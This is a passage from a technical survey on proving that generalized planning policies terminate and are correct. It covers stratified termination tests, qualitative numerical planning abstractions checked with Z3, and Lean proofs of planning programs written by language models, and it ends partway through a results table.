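{¬A, m = 0}   ↦ {A}           go back to room A
```

No rule increases *n*, so *n* has rank 0. Among the rules that leave *n* unchanged, none increases *m*, so *m* has rank 1. The robot can go to room B only when *m* > 0 and return only when *m* = 0. In each case its location can change in only one direction, so *A* has rank 2.

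Bonet and Geffner prove that every stratified policy terminates. If a run never ended, at least one feature would have to go up and down infinitely often, because every step changes some feature. Let *f* be such a feature with the lowest rank. It cannot have rank 0, so it is monotone given some *g* of lower rank, and *g* changes only finitely often. After the last change of *g*, the remaining rules can move *f* in only one direction, which contradicts the choice of *f*.

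The test takes polynomial time because it can assign the ranks one after another, starting with the monotone features. An older test, SIEVE, examines a graph with one node for each combination of zero or non-zero feature values, so the graph for a policy with 15 features has up to 32,768 nodes. The newer test is weaker, since some terminating policies are not stratified. The Spanner policy of Francès and colleagues fails both tests because its first rule does not have to change any feature. The policy terminates only because the man cannot walk back. If the domain had an action for waiting, the rule would let him wait forever.

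*Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) introduces a more general test, GenSieve, for programs that change variables by known amounts. A loop that adds one ball and then removes two must end, but a test that tracks only whether the number of balls goes up or down cannot prove this. According to Geffner and Bonet, termination is undecidable in this setting, so GenSieve sometimes gives no answer.

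A successful termination test guarantees termination across the whole domain and does not require a description of the instance family. The proof uses only the rules, so it also covers unintended instances, such as those with rings of blocks.

### Learning terminating policies from plans

Bonet and Geffner built the test into a learning method that does not need the full state space. A conventional planner first solves a training instance, and the transitions in its plan count as good. The program then must choose features that meet a list of requirements. For example, each good transition must change at least one chosen feature, and each bad transition must differ from every good one in how it changes some chosen feature. Each requirement has a set of features that would satisfy it, and the program must choose at least one feature from each set, which is the hitting set problem. A fast greedy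 algorithm solves this problem approximately and adds features only in combinations that keep the policy stratified.

Next, the program runs the policy on the training instances. If the policy gets stuck, the planner supplies a good transition from that state. If the policy enters a dead end, the program labels the last transition as bad. The program then chooses features again. It treats a state as a dead end if the planner finds no plan from there, so it may wrongly reject a solvable state but never accepts a real dead end.

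The method found policies for 20 of 34 domains and variants. For 14 of the 20, the final policy came from a single instance. The table shows six of the 20. Verification here means checking the policy on all the training instances.

| Domain | Training instances | Used for final policy | Features in pool | Rules | Verification (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 1 | 6,154 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
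| Childsnack | 10 | 1 | 2,900 | 8 | 32 | 36 |
| Spanner | 270 | 1 | 13,679 | 3 | 176 | 210 |
| Visitall | 460 | 1 | 146,085 | 3 | 992 | 1,110 |
| Zenotravel, one plane | 73 | 7 | 24,959 | 18 | 2,906 | 5,406 |
| Sokoban, one box, 7 × 7 | 8 | 5 | 115,214 | 50 | 896 | 28,197 |

The largest pool, for a version of Logistics with one truck, had 262,509 features. Bonet and Geffner describe the Sokoban policy, which has 50 rules for eight instances, as highly overfitted.

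Three of the 14 failures, in Freecell, Satellite and a version of Blocksworld, were timeouts after 12 hours. In the other 11 domains, the planner took a step that changed none of the features, so no rule could describe the step as progress. This happened on the first attempt in Rovers, despite a pool of 190,064 features, and in Tidybot, a household robot domain, with 59,402. Bonet and Geffner believe that more complex features from the same grammar would not help in most of these cases. The missing properties apparently cannot be expressed in C2, the two-variable counting logic that also limits GNNs. In such cases the rule learner returns no policy, whereas a GNN still returns one that may be wrong.

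### What termination does not prove

Termination rules out running forever, but a stratified policy can still fail on a new instance by reaching a state where no rule allows a transition or by entering a dead end. The learning program checks for both problems, but only on the training instances. Checking for them on other instances requires a hand proof or further tests.

A policy that is proven to terminate can still fail to reach the goal. The policy learned for Childsnack solved all ten training instances and provably terminates on every instance of the domain, but it solved only 50 of 120 larger instances, even with a short search whenever no rule applied. The Blocksworld policy solved all 30 test instances, which had 20 to 45 blocks, but it also needed the search in some states because no rule applied there, so the policy itself was not closed. Ten of the 14 policies in this test solved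 every instance without search.

### A theorem about the learning method

It would be better to prove once that a learning method always produces correct rules than to prove each policy separately. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, prove this under certain conditions for their system Moose. Moose takes one goal atom at a time, finds a shortest plan for it, and works backwards through the plan to find out which facts each step needed. For a set of required atoms *g* and an action *a*, the atoms required before the action are

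regr(*g*, *a*) = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*),

where add(*a*) contains the atoms that the action makes true and pre(*a*) its preconditions. The action must contribute at least one atom to *g* and must not make any of them false.

In the Moose example, a robot has to bring a cake from the backyard to the kitchen. Before the last action, which puts the cake down, the robot must be in the kitchen and holding the cake. One action earlier, it must be in the backyard and holding the cake. The required facts do not include the dog's being in the kitchen. Moose then replaces the names with variables, which gives rules such as "if the robot holds an object that belongs elsewhere, go there and put it down".

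As Geffner and Bonet summarize the theorem, it covers problems whose goal atoms can be achieved one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier progress, and with at most a fixed number of steps for each. The cake domain qualifies because the robot can move directly between any two locations, so delivering an object never takes more than a few actions. The reward grids and Spanner don't qualify because their distances have no upper limit. In Spanner, a shortest plan for the first nut would also leave the other spanners behind.

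### Learned descriptions of dead ends

Rules can also handle actions with uncertain outcomes. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, assume that if a policy keeps taking the same action in the same state, every possible outcome eventually occurs. A policy solves an instance if, under this assumption, it always reaches the goal, even if it revisits states along the way.

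Avoiding dead ends is harder here because the policy chooses the action but not its outcome. In addition to the rules, Hofmann and Geffner therefore learn constraints that describe dead ends. The policy takes an action if at least one possible outcome satisfies a rule and no possible outcome satisfies a constraint.

A program labels the dead ends in the training instances by first marking every state from which no sequence of actions and outcomes leads to the goal. It then deletes each action that might lead to a marked state, marks the states that can no longer reach the goal, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

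In the Acrobatics domain, an acrobat has to reach the end of a beam, and the only ladder is at its start. Walking along the beam can end in a fall. Jumping skips a segment, but the fall can break the acrobat's leg, which makes any further movement impossible. The learned policy uses the distance *d* to the goal, whether the acrobat is up on the beam (*U*), and whether the leg is broken (*B*):

```
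{U, d > 0, ¬B} ↦ {d↓}              move forward on the beam
{¬U, ¬B}       ↦ {U}  or  {d↑}     climb up, or walk back to the ladder
constraint: {B, ¬U}                never risk a broken leg on the ground
```

The policy never jumps, because one possible outcome of a jump satisfies the constraint. Only jumps can break a leg, so the policy never reaches a dead end. On the ground, each step back brings the acrobat closer to the ladder, and on the beam, each successful step forward brings the goal closer. A fall sends the acrobat back to the ladder, but on some later attempt the acrobat will reach the end of the beam without falling. The argument works for beams of any length, although the program learned the policy from three instances with at most three objects each.

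Hofmann and Geffner also prove that the learned policies for two other domains, Doors and Islands, are correct. In experiments, their method found policies that solved all available instances in seven of 12 domains. In four of the others, learning ran into memory or solver limits, and in the fifth, the method found no suitable features. A variant that forbids certain transitions instead of certain states solved two more domains.

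The constraints are the weakest part of the guarantee, because each one records which features are true or positive in some dead end of a training instance. A larger instance may contain a dead end with a combination of values that never occurred in training, which the policy could then enter. Hofmann and Geffner's general theorem therefore assumes that the constraints cover every dead end in the family, and someone has to prove this for each domain.

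### Rules proposed by a language model

Generating every feature up to a given complexity quickly becomes impractical because the number of features grows exponentially. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues instead use a language model, ChatGPT 5.5, to propose features and rules. A symbolic checker then explores every run that the policy allows on each training task. If the policy fails, the checker returns either a cycle or a state in which no rule applies, and the model revises its proposal.

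The checker detects dead ends indirectly, because a policy that enters one must later get stuck or loop. If the check succeeds, every run on every training task reaches the goal, so the policy is closed, safe and acyclic on those tasks. The proof covers only the training tasks, of which there are at most 100 per domain. The framework does not test for structural termination, so even acyclicity is unproven outside the training set. After the proof, the program runs the policy once on each of a set of larger validation tasks. Drexler and colleagues say this does not certify the policy for all tasks.

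The policies nevertheless solved 1,370 of 1,410 larger test tasks from 15 domains. Some of their features had a complexity of up to 100, compared with a limit of 8 or 9 in the work of Francès and colleagues. The policies also solved all 100 test tasks in the full Logistics domain, where the hitting-set method had failed. The new grammar can chain two roles, so a rule can check whether a truck is in a package's destination city.

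All 40 failures were in Driverlog, in which drivers, trucks and packages each have their own destinations. The policy had passed the proof on all 100 training tasks and had solved all 100 validation tasks. It relied on the distance between the set of drivers and the set of their destinations, which is zero as soon as one driver is at any driver's destination, even if that destination is another driver's. The validation tasks had more locations than the training tasks but at most two drivers, while the test tasks had up to four.

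In Floortile, by contrast, the policy solved all 100 test tasks, even though three of the 100 training tasks remained unproved. The checker rejects a policy if any allowed run fails, whereas a test follows only one run.

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) restores the termination guarantee. Its learning loop accepts a policy only if it is structurally terminating and solves every training task. The paper also proves that termination limits the length of every run to a polynomial in the number of objects. A new kind of rule marks choices where only one option has to work, such as which box to push in Sokoban, and the program backtracks if an option fails. The program searches for a complete plan before executing anything, so a wrong choice only takes extra time. The system solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks.

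The polynomial limit also means that there are families no policy of this kind can solve. The shortest solutions to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle grow exponentially with the number of discs, so a policy with polynomially long runs cannot solve every instance. If such a policy solved every solvable Sokoban puzzle, NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist believes.

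## Proofs through abstractions of the whole family

The termination test shows that a rule-based policy must stop, but not that some action fits one of its rules in every state before the goal. For learned rules, people had to prove this by hand. Another line of work makes this a separate claim that a program can check. This approach replaces the family of instances with one small abstract problem, solves it once, and proves that the solution carries over to every instance.

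### Counters that are either zero or positive

The usual abstract problem is a qualitative numerical planning problem, or QNP. As defined in *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019), a QNP has Boolean variables and non-negative numerical variables. An action can test only whether a number is zero or positive, and can raise or lower it only by an unspecified amount. The initial condition also specifies only whether each number is zero or positive, so a single QNP covers infinitely many starting values. A policy may depend only on the Boolean variables and on which numbers are zero, so with *k* variables in total it must choose an action in at most 2^*k* cases.

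The only numerical fact QNPs use is that a variable eventually reaches zero if it keeps decreasing and never increases. A minimum step size rules out endless, ever smaller decreases. Because the variables cannot be used as counters, an algorithm can always decide whether a QNP has a solution.

In a bounded QNP, each increase or decrease is exactly one. This is closer to real planning domains, where an action usually moves one object at a time. But counters that change by one and can be tested for zero are enough to simulate any computer program. As Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types*, it is therefore undecidable whether a bounded QNP has a solution. Every solution of a QNP also solves the bounded version, because one is among the amounts by which a QNP variable may change. The converse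 is false, because the loop mentioned earlier, which adds one ball and then removes two, is certain to end only if every step is exactly one.

### Gripper with any number of balls

In Gripper, the robot carries balls from room A to room B. As before, *n* is the number of balls in room A, *m* is the number that the robot holds, and *A* is true when the robot is in room A. Four abstract actions are enough:

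```
pick:    A, n > 0, m = 0   →  n↓, m↑
go:      A                 →  ¬A
drop:    ¬A, m > 0         →  m↓
return:  ¬A                →  A
```

At the start *A* is true, *n* > 0 and *m* = 0. The goal is *n* = 0 and *m* = 0. This policy solves the abstract problem:

```
A,  n > 0, m = 0:   pick
A,  m > 0:          go
¬A, m > 0:          drop
¬A, n > 0, m = 0:   return
```

The policy can reach seven of the eight combinations of values. One is the goal, and the policy has an action for each of the other six. The policy is also guaranteed to terminate, for the same reason as the Gripper rules in the previous section.

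To run the policy on a real instance, the robot translates `pick` as "pick up any ball in room A with any gripper" and `drop` as "put down any ball you are holding". With two balls, the pair (*n*, *m*) goes from (2, 0) through (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0), and the robot needs seven actions, or 4*k* − 1 for *k* balls. The plans are longer than necessary if the robot has two grippers, since it carries one ball at a time. A third variable counting free grippers would let it carry a ball in each.

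Bonet and Geffner describe a translation that lets an ordinary planner for actions with uncertain outcomes find such policies. It gives each decrease two possible outcomes, leaving the variable positive or making it zero. But these planners rely on the assumption that an action repeated often enough will eventually have every outcome. Suppose the robot could also put a ball back in room A. A planner might then accept a policy that keeps picking up a ball and putting it back until a pickup empties the room. With two real balls, the robot would do this forever. A QNP solver must therefore also test for termination, or use a more elaborate translation by Bonet and Geffner that rules out such loops. They prove that deciding whether a QNP has a solution is EXP-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time.

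### Soundness and completeness

Solving the abstract problem proves nothing about real robots unless the abstract actions describe them correctly. According to Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2019), in *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, an abstraction is sound for a family if two conditions hold in every instance:

1. The initial state satisfies the abstract initial condition, and every state that satisfies the abstract goal is a real goal state.
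2. Whenever an abstract action is applicable in a reachable state, at least one real action is applicable and changes the features in the way that the abstract action describes.

The Gripper abstraction meets both conditions if there are two rooms, at least one gripper, at least one ball in room A, and nothing in the grippers at the start. When *m* = 0, all grippers are free, so the robot can pick up a ball whenever *n* > 0. When *n* = 0 and *m* = 0, every ball is in room B, because a ball is always in one of the rooms or in a gripper. The abstraction would be unsound if the goal were only *n* = 0, since the robot could still be holding the last ball.

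If an abstraction is sound and a policy solves it, every run that follows the policy reaches the goal, in every instance of the family. The guarantee therefore covers all three properties from the first section, not only safety.

Dong and colleagues call an abstraction complete if, conversely, every instance of the abstract problem has a counterpart in the real family. When an abstraction is both sound and complete, a policy solves it exactly when the translated policy solves every real instance. A correctness guarantee needs only soundness, which ensures that a solver will not accept a bad policy. Without completeness, the abstract problem may include cases that never occur, and a solver may reject a good policy because it fails in one of them.

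### Deriving the conditions for soundness

Earlier work learned abstractions from sampled transitions, so they were guaranteed to be sound only for the sample. Bonet and colleagues developed a method that derives a first-order formula for each abstract action from the domain and the abstraction. The abstraction is sound for any instance whose initial state and goal fit it, provided the formulas hold in every reachable state of that instance.

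One of their examples is the task of clearing block A in Blocksworld. The only feature is the number *n* of blocks above A, and the only abstract action lowers *n* when it is positive. The method works out, for each action schema, which objects a feature will count after the action, using a formula about the state before it. Here *n* falls if at least one block stops being above A and no block newly gets there. The derived condition is roughly this: if any block is above A, then some clear block *x* lies on a block *y*, *y* is A or is above A, and every chain from *x* down to A goes through *y*. (An alternative covers moving *x* onto another block instead of the table.)

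Ordinary towers satisfy the condition, but a ring of A, B and C does not, because A has blocks above it and none of them is clear. The method therefore excludes rings without an explicit rule against them, which the legality axioms described earlier needed.

The method approximates in two places. First-order logic cannot compare the sizes of two arbitrary sets, so the method detects an increase or decrease only if objects join the counted set or leave it, but not both. First-order logic also cannot always express how a transitive closure such as "above" changes, so Bonet and colleagues use separate necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a chain of blocks is certain to survive an action that removes no links. Because of these approximations, an instance may violate the derived formulas even though the abstraction is sound for it.

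For Gripper, the formulas follow from facts that planners can compute automatically, for instance that a ball is never both in a room and in a gripper. The abstraction is therefore sound for any number of balls and grippers. Another example, in which an abstract action adds an edge to a directed graph without changing whether there is a path from *s* to *t*, is unsound. The derived condition requires a missing edge that would not create such a path, and there is none if, say, the graph already has every possible edge.

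The method produces the formulas but does not check whether they hold in all reachable states. Bonet and colleagues left that step to future work and suggested using theorem provers for it.

### Checking soundness automatically

Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023), in *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, built a system that does use a prover. The user supplies the domain, a bounded QNP, a translation of its variables and actions into the domain's terms, and a list of state constraints, which are facts that hold in every reachable state. For Gripper there are six, such as "no gripper holds two different balls". The system then generates formulas that express four conditions:

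1. The real initial condition implies the abstract one.
2. Each abstract action is applicable exactly when its translation is.
3. Each translated action has the effects that the abstract action lists.
4. The abstract goal implies the real goal.

The SMT solver Z3 checks the formulas. Gripper has 13 of them, written in terms of "every ball" and "some gripper", so each proof covers any number of objects.

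Z3 has no built-in way to count the objects with a property. But in a bounded QNP the system only has to handle counter changes of one. A counter rises by one if exactly one object gains the property and none loses it, which first-order logic can express without using the total.

Transitive closure is harder. If the robot takes block A off block B, "above" becomes the closure of the old `on` relation without that pair. The system can encode in Z3 that the new relation is transitive, but not that it is the smallest transitive relation containing the updated `on`. Z3's proofs must therefore also hold for relations with extra pairs, so it cannot derive, for example, that something is directly on block A if anything is above A. Whatever Z3 does prove is still correct, because the proof covers the real relation too.

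Z3 verified the abstractions for all seven test domains in 38 seconds altogether:

| Domain | Task | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ClearA | clear a given block | 4.2 |
| OnAB | put block A on block B, starting in different towers | 10.2 |
| Gripper | move all balls to the other room | 7.0 |
| Logistics | carry goods from one place to another with one vehicle | 6.0 |
| GetLast | go through a linked list to the end | 3.5 |
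| FindA | find a given element in a linked list | 3.5 |
| Corner | walk to the corner of a rectangular grid | 3.6 |

These tasks are simple, and the Logistics domain here is much simpler than the usual one with trucks, airplanes and several cities. The abstractions for ClearA and OnAB came from earlier work on learning from samples, and Cui and colleagues provided the other five. The system had no failures, but it was not tested on any unsound abstractions. The four conditions are sufficient for soundness but not necessary, so the system can return only "True" or "Unknown". An earlier version, described in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022), returned "False" when a proof failed, which was too strong.

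A "True" also depends on the state constraints the user supplies. The system assumes that these constraints hold in every reachable state, and none of the proof tasks it generates checks this. A wrong constraint could therefore let an unsound abstraction pass.

Mistakes enter such specifications easily, and the paper itself contains two. It gives the abstract goal for Gripper as no balls left in the first room, which would be true while the robot still holds the last ones. The formula for "exactly one object gains the property" is, as printed, also true when several objects gain it. That would be good enough for an ordinary QNP, where an increase can have any size, but not for a bounded one. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and the program may not contain these mistakes.

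### Building the abstraction from one instance

Dong and colleagues construct abstractions from a single instance instead of writing them by hand. They group interchangeable objects into bags and give each bag a counter. Two objects are interchangeable in a state if they have the same type, the same goal and the same properties. In one version of Gripper, four white balls start in the first room and belong in the second, and four black balls must go the other way. The four white balls form one bag. When the robot picks up one of them, that bag's counter falls by one and the counter for held white balls rises by one.

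The counters must be independent, because a QNP cannot express equations between them. If one set of counters divided the held balls by colour and another divided the occupied grippers by battery level, the two sets would have to add up to the same total. The method therefore counts pairs of a ball and the gripper holding it.

The method works only for object types where no predicate or action involves two objects of that type. This excludes the blocks in Blocksworld, because `on` relates two blocks. Each object must also satisfy exactly one predicate from each of several groups. For example, a ball is either in a room or in a gripper. Dong and colleagues prove that the abstraction is sound and complete if, in addition, no action changes a counter by more than one.

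The proof covers all instances that have the same bags, of any size, and the same objects outside the bags. A Gripper abstraction for two rooms covers any number of balls but not a third room. In Logistics, only the packages go into bags, so the guarantee would hold for any number of packages but only for the given trucks, airplanes and locations.

Constructing the abstraction is fast. The average problem in the Nomystery domain has 283 million ground actions, and the program reduced these to 3,654 abstract actions in under seven seconds. Solving the abstract problem is much harder. Since bounded QNPs are undecidable, Dong and colleagues wrote a solver that may miss a solution but never returns a wrong one. It first applies SIEVE, the older termination test, then accepts each remaining simple loop in which some counter falls more often than it rises.

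With limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB, the solver succeeded in only three of nine domains, and only on the smaller versions of two of them:

- It solved the simplest Gripper version with two rooms in 0.02 seconds, whether there were seven or 22 balls and grippers. With three rooms it ran out of memory.
- It solved a Ferry problem with two locations in under 0.01 seconds, but ran out of memory with six.
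- It solved TyreWorld, a domain about changing wheels, in 0.003 seconds.
- It ran out of time or memory in Logistics, Transport, Elevators, Floortile, Nomystery and Zenotravel.

The number of balls makes no difference because it does not appear in the abstract problem, but the numbers of rooms and locations matter because each room or location needs its own counters. The Logistics problem has 10 counters and 20 Boolean variables, which allow up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) abstract states.

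### Abstractions proposed by language models

A language model can also suggest an abstraction. In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave four models a PDDL domain and a few training instances and asked for features, abstract actions and a translation between the two levels. A program then checked whether a solver could solve the QNP, whether the solution worked on the abstract version of each training instance, whether real actions matched its steps, and whether those actions reached the real goal. If a check failed, the model received an error report and could retry up to ten times.

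The table shows the share of test instances that the abstractions from GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, solved. Each figure is an average over four runs with ten instances of 10 to 30 objects:

| Domain | With error reports | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Heavy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ferry | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Gripper | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Miconic | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Spanner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
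| Forest | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No model solved any instance of Spanner or Forest. In Spanner, GPT-5.2 kept proposing an abstract action that walks to the next spanner. This may take several real steps, but the framework translates each abstract action into exactly one real step. The model also often wrongly assumed that the man could walk back. In Forest, a hiker crosses a grid, and the natural feature is a distance between coordinates, which the framework's logic cannot express. Stronger models have appeared since, but they would still be limited by the one-step translation and by what the logic can express.

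The checks cover only the training instances, and Cui and colleagues (2026) say that these checks cannot guarantee correctness. The score of 1.00 for Ferry is therefore test evidence, not a proof. The 2023 verifier could in principle supply a proof, at least for abstractions whose counters change by one, but the 2026 study did not use it.

### Why Spanner resists

Spanner poses a more serious problem than multi-step walks because a QNP cannot compare two counters. Suppose a QNP has one counter for loose nuts and another for usable spanners. Its initial condition can require both counters to be positive, but it cannot require at least as many spanners as nuts. The abstract problem therefore includes the case of two nuts and one spanner, which no policy can solve, so it has no solution. A bounded QNP has the same limitation. One could define a feature that makes the comparison, but the 2023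 verifier tracks how many objects have a property, not which of two totals is larger.

In the domains where these methods produce proofs, such as Gripper, Ferry and single-vehicle Logistics, progress usually means moving one object at a time, the order matters little, and the counters do not have to be compared. ClearA and OnAB involve only one or two particular blocks, not the full problem of building any requested set of towers.

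### Checking a neural policy against an abstract solution

A sound abstraction could also help to verify a neural network, though none of these papers reports trying this. By the soundness theorem, the network is correct on the whole family if, in every reachable state, it chooses a real action that matches the abstract solution's action. Verification then requires checking single decisions instead of runs of any length.

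For a GNN, however, the single decisions range over states with any number of objects, which leads back to the undecidable questions of Sälzer and Lange. The question is decidable on one instance, and a method like policy predicate abstraction might answer it, but only for that instance.

A good network can also fail the check. For example, a network that picks up two balls before leaving room A would reach the goal sooner, but it violates the abstract solution above, which allows only one. It would pass under a more permissive abstraction that counts free grippers.

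Checking the network while it runs is easier. Before each step, a monitor computes the features, looks up what the abstract solution requires, and tests whether the network's action has that effect. If not, the monitor substitutes an action that does. Soundness guarantees that such an action exists, so the combined system reaches the goal on every instance of the family, however bad the network is. But building the monitor requires the abstract solution, which is already a proven general policy. The network can therefore contribute only better plans, for instance by choosing which ball to pick up first when some are closer than others.

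## Machine-checked proofs of programs written by language models

QNPs fail on Spanner because they cannot compare the number of spanners with the number of nuts. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, can express that comparison. Stein and colleagues had a language model write a program meant to solve every instance of a domain and then write a proof that it does, which they checked with Lean. In September 2026 they reported proofs for 12 of 13 benchmark domains, including Spanner and Blocksworld.

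A generalized plan is a program that takes an instance as input and uses loops and conditionals to produce a whole plan for it. It is complete if it solves every instance in the specified family.

### Earlier programs and earlier proofs

*Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 describe a strategy for a domain in words, turn it into a Python program, and correct the program when it failed on training instances. This worked well in five of seven domains, but a wrong strategy always led to a wrong program. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the strategy before turning it into a program. The model wrote the strategy as pseudocode and followed it step by step on small instances, and a validator checked the resulting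 plans. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best configuration solved 82% of the test instances on average across 17 domains. In 14 of those domains, at least one run produced a program that solved every test instance.

They then analysed the programs with perfect scores by hand and concluded that each solves every instance its domain's generator can produce. Most of these programs loop, handling one goal atom per pass, so a larger instance only means more passes. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) later evolved programs to produce short plans. These programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, against 0.93 for the best conventional planners, but the team evaluated them only by testing.

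The first machine-checked work in this area concerned heuristics, functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. Abdulaziz, Pommerening and Corrêa (2022), in *Mechanically Proving Guarantees of Generalized Heuristics*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL on Miconic, a domain in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. Their heuristic adds up a number for each passenger:

- 5 for a passenger waiting on a floor where the lift is not
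- 4 for one waiting where the lift is
- 3 for one aboard, away from the destination
- 2 for one aboard at the destination
- 1 for one who has arrived

An Isabelle proof shows that in every alive state of every instance, some action lowers the heuristic's total, so a search that always moves to a state with a lower total never has to backtrack. A person had to guide Isabelle through the main steps, and the proof assumes ten invariants that had not yet been proved.

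### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is code that has this type. A small program called the kernel checks whether the code has the type. People and language models rarely write this code directly. They write tactics, which are commands such as "do induction on this list" or "rewrite with this equation", and Lean constructs the code from them. The kernel checks the code the same way however it was produced, so the author of the proof does not need to be reliable.

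Because programs and statements share one language, a theorem can refer to the exact program that will later run. A theorem about all valid instances of a domain covers infinitely many cases, just as a theorem about all natural numbers does.

### From PDDL to Lean

Lean needs a definition of the Spanner domain before it can prove anything about it. A language model could write one, but it might define an easier domain by mistake. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of logical reasoning problems, reports that valid proofs "do not guarantee faithful formalizations". Stein and colleagues therefore wrote a converter, an ordinary Python program that translates every domain by the same fixed rules.

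The converter numbers the objects and turns each predicate into a function from numbers to true or false. In the nine-object instance, bob is 0, the shed is 7 and location1 is 5, so the function for `link` returns true for (7, 5). The static part of the state holds the object list and the predicates that no action can change, such as `link`, and the dynamic part holds the other predicates. A goal assigns each atom "must be true", "must be false" or "no requirement".

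Each action schema becomes two functions, one for the precondition and one for the effect. Two further functions extend them to plans:

- *ValidPlan*(π, *s*) states that every action in the plan π is applicable when its turn comes, starting from the state *s*.
- *runPlan*(π, *s*) computes the state after all the actions, whether or not they were applicable.

A correct plan has to pass both tests. If *runPlan* were the only test, a plan in which bob tightens both nuts from the shed without a spanner would pass, because the effect function would still mark them as tightened.

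Stein and colleagues argue that the translation preserves meaning because applying an action in PDDL and then translating the new state gives the same result as translating first and applying the action in Lean. A plan that is correct in Lean is therefore correct for the original instance. The kernel does not check this pen-and-paper argument, so the guarantee depends on the converter as well as the kernel. The converter supports types and conjunctive, possibly negated, conditions, but not action costs.

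### Validity constraints and invariants

The user defines the family of instances with two predicates, *ValidInit* for initial states and *ValidGoal* for goals. For Spanner they include the following constraints:

- No location is reachable from itself along the links.
- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- All nuts are loose at the start.
- The goal requires every nut to be tightened.

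Lean can express the first constraint directly because its logic has transitive closure, and the second because it can count the items in a list. Other constraints are less obvious. The count runs over the object list, so a spanner listed twice would be counted as two. The theorem is false unless a constraint excludes such lists. *ValidGoal* likewise has to exclude goals that also require bob to be back in the shed.

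Stein and colleagues wrote the constraints themselves, using the generators, example instances, domain descriptions and PDDL files. They also supplied invariants, for example that every nut is always tightened or loose. The invariants are part of the definition of a valid state, and the language model must prove, in up to five attempts, that each action schema preserves them. This improves on the work of Abdulaziz and colleagues and the QNP verifier of Cui and colleagues, which both assumed their invariants without proving them.

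As printed, the invariant about nuts does not rule out a nut that starts out tightened, because its "or" allows a nut to be both loose and tightened. A separate requirement is therefore needed, contrary to the paper, but omitting it is harmless in Spanner because such a nut already satisfies the goal.

### The completeness theorem

A generalized plan is a Lean function *solve* that takes an initial state *s* and a goal *g* and returns a list of actions. In words, the theorem says that for every valid initial state and every valid goal, each action in the returned plan is applicable when its turn comes, and the plan ends in a state that satisfies the goal. In symbols:

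∀*s*, *g*: *ValidInit*(*s*) ∧ *ValidGoal*(*s*, *g*) → *ValidPlan*(*solve*(*s*, *g*), *s*) ∧ *SatisfiesGoal*(*runPlan*(*solve*(*s*, *g*), *s*), *g*)

The program that the language model wrote for Spanner is about 100 lines long and works like this:

```
find the man and his location
repeat:
    pick up every usable spanner here
    if a link leads on, walk along it; otherwise stop
for each loose nut:
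    tighten it with a usable spanner that the man carries
```

For the nine-object instance it returns the shortest plan.

The walking loop also has a counter, because Lean must verify that the function always terminates. The counter starts at the number of objects and falls by one with each walk. On a path with a cycle, the counter would run out and leave bob at an arbitrary location. Without cycles, bob visits each location at most once, so he reaches the gate before the counter runs out.

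Stein and colleagues print the program but not the finished proof, for which the model wrote 46 lemmas and other declarations. The program and the constraints suggest an argument along these lines:

1. At each location the program goes through the object list. By induction along the list, every pickup is applicable and no usable spanner remains there.
2. The next step is an induction along the path. The claim is that from any location the program produces an applicable plan that takes bob to the gate with every usable spanner he already had or that lay there or further on. At the gate, this follows from step 1. At an earlier location, bob collects what is there, the link allows him to walk on, and the claim for the next location covers the rest.
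3. Applied to the shed, the claim says that bob arrives at the gate with all the spanners, which are at least as many as the nuts.
4. Each tightening uses up one spanner and leaves one loose nut fewer. By induction along the list of nuts, bob never runs out of spanners.
5. At the end no nut is loose, so by the invariant every nut is tightened.

Step 2 requires the lemma that if one plan is applicable in *s* and a second is applicable in the resulting state, then the first followed by the second is applicable in *s*. The model receives this lemma and others about what each action changes and leaves unchanged. A symbolic program generates these lemmas for every domain.

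If the program stopped collecting at ten spanners, step 3 would fail for eleven nuts, and no proof of the theorem could exist. The proof also covers every order of the object list, which can affect the output of such programs. Stein, Hodel and colleagues could only test their Python programs with four random orders per instance.

### Results on 13 domains

Stein and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to write the programs and the proofs. They chose 13 of the 17 domains from the 2025 study. They left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, Beluga because language models struggle to find a strategy for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it was hard to specify which instances are solvable.

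The model wrote a working program for all 13 domains, ten at the first attempt and three after one correction. A program counted as working if Lean accepted it and it solved six small instances. The high success rate is unsurprising because the model received strategies from the earlier study that Stein and colleagues had checked and, where necessary, revised. The experiment therefore shows much more about the model's ability to prove than about its ability to invent strategies.

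In the basic method, the model wrote the whole proof at once and could revise it up to six times. This produced proofs for seven domains. For the other six, the model returned a message that the proof was too complex to give in one piece. Stein and colleagues then had it write a proof sketch that stated every lemma needed but left some unproved. Lean checked the declarations one at a time, and the model repaired any that failed without having to change those already accepted. This produced proofs for five more domains.

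| Domain | Method | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Declarations the model wrote for the proof | Total time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
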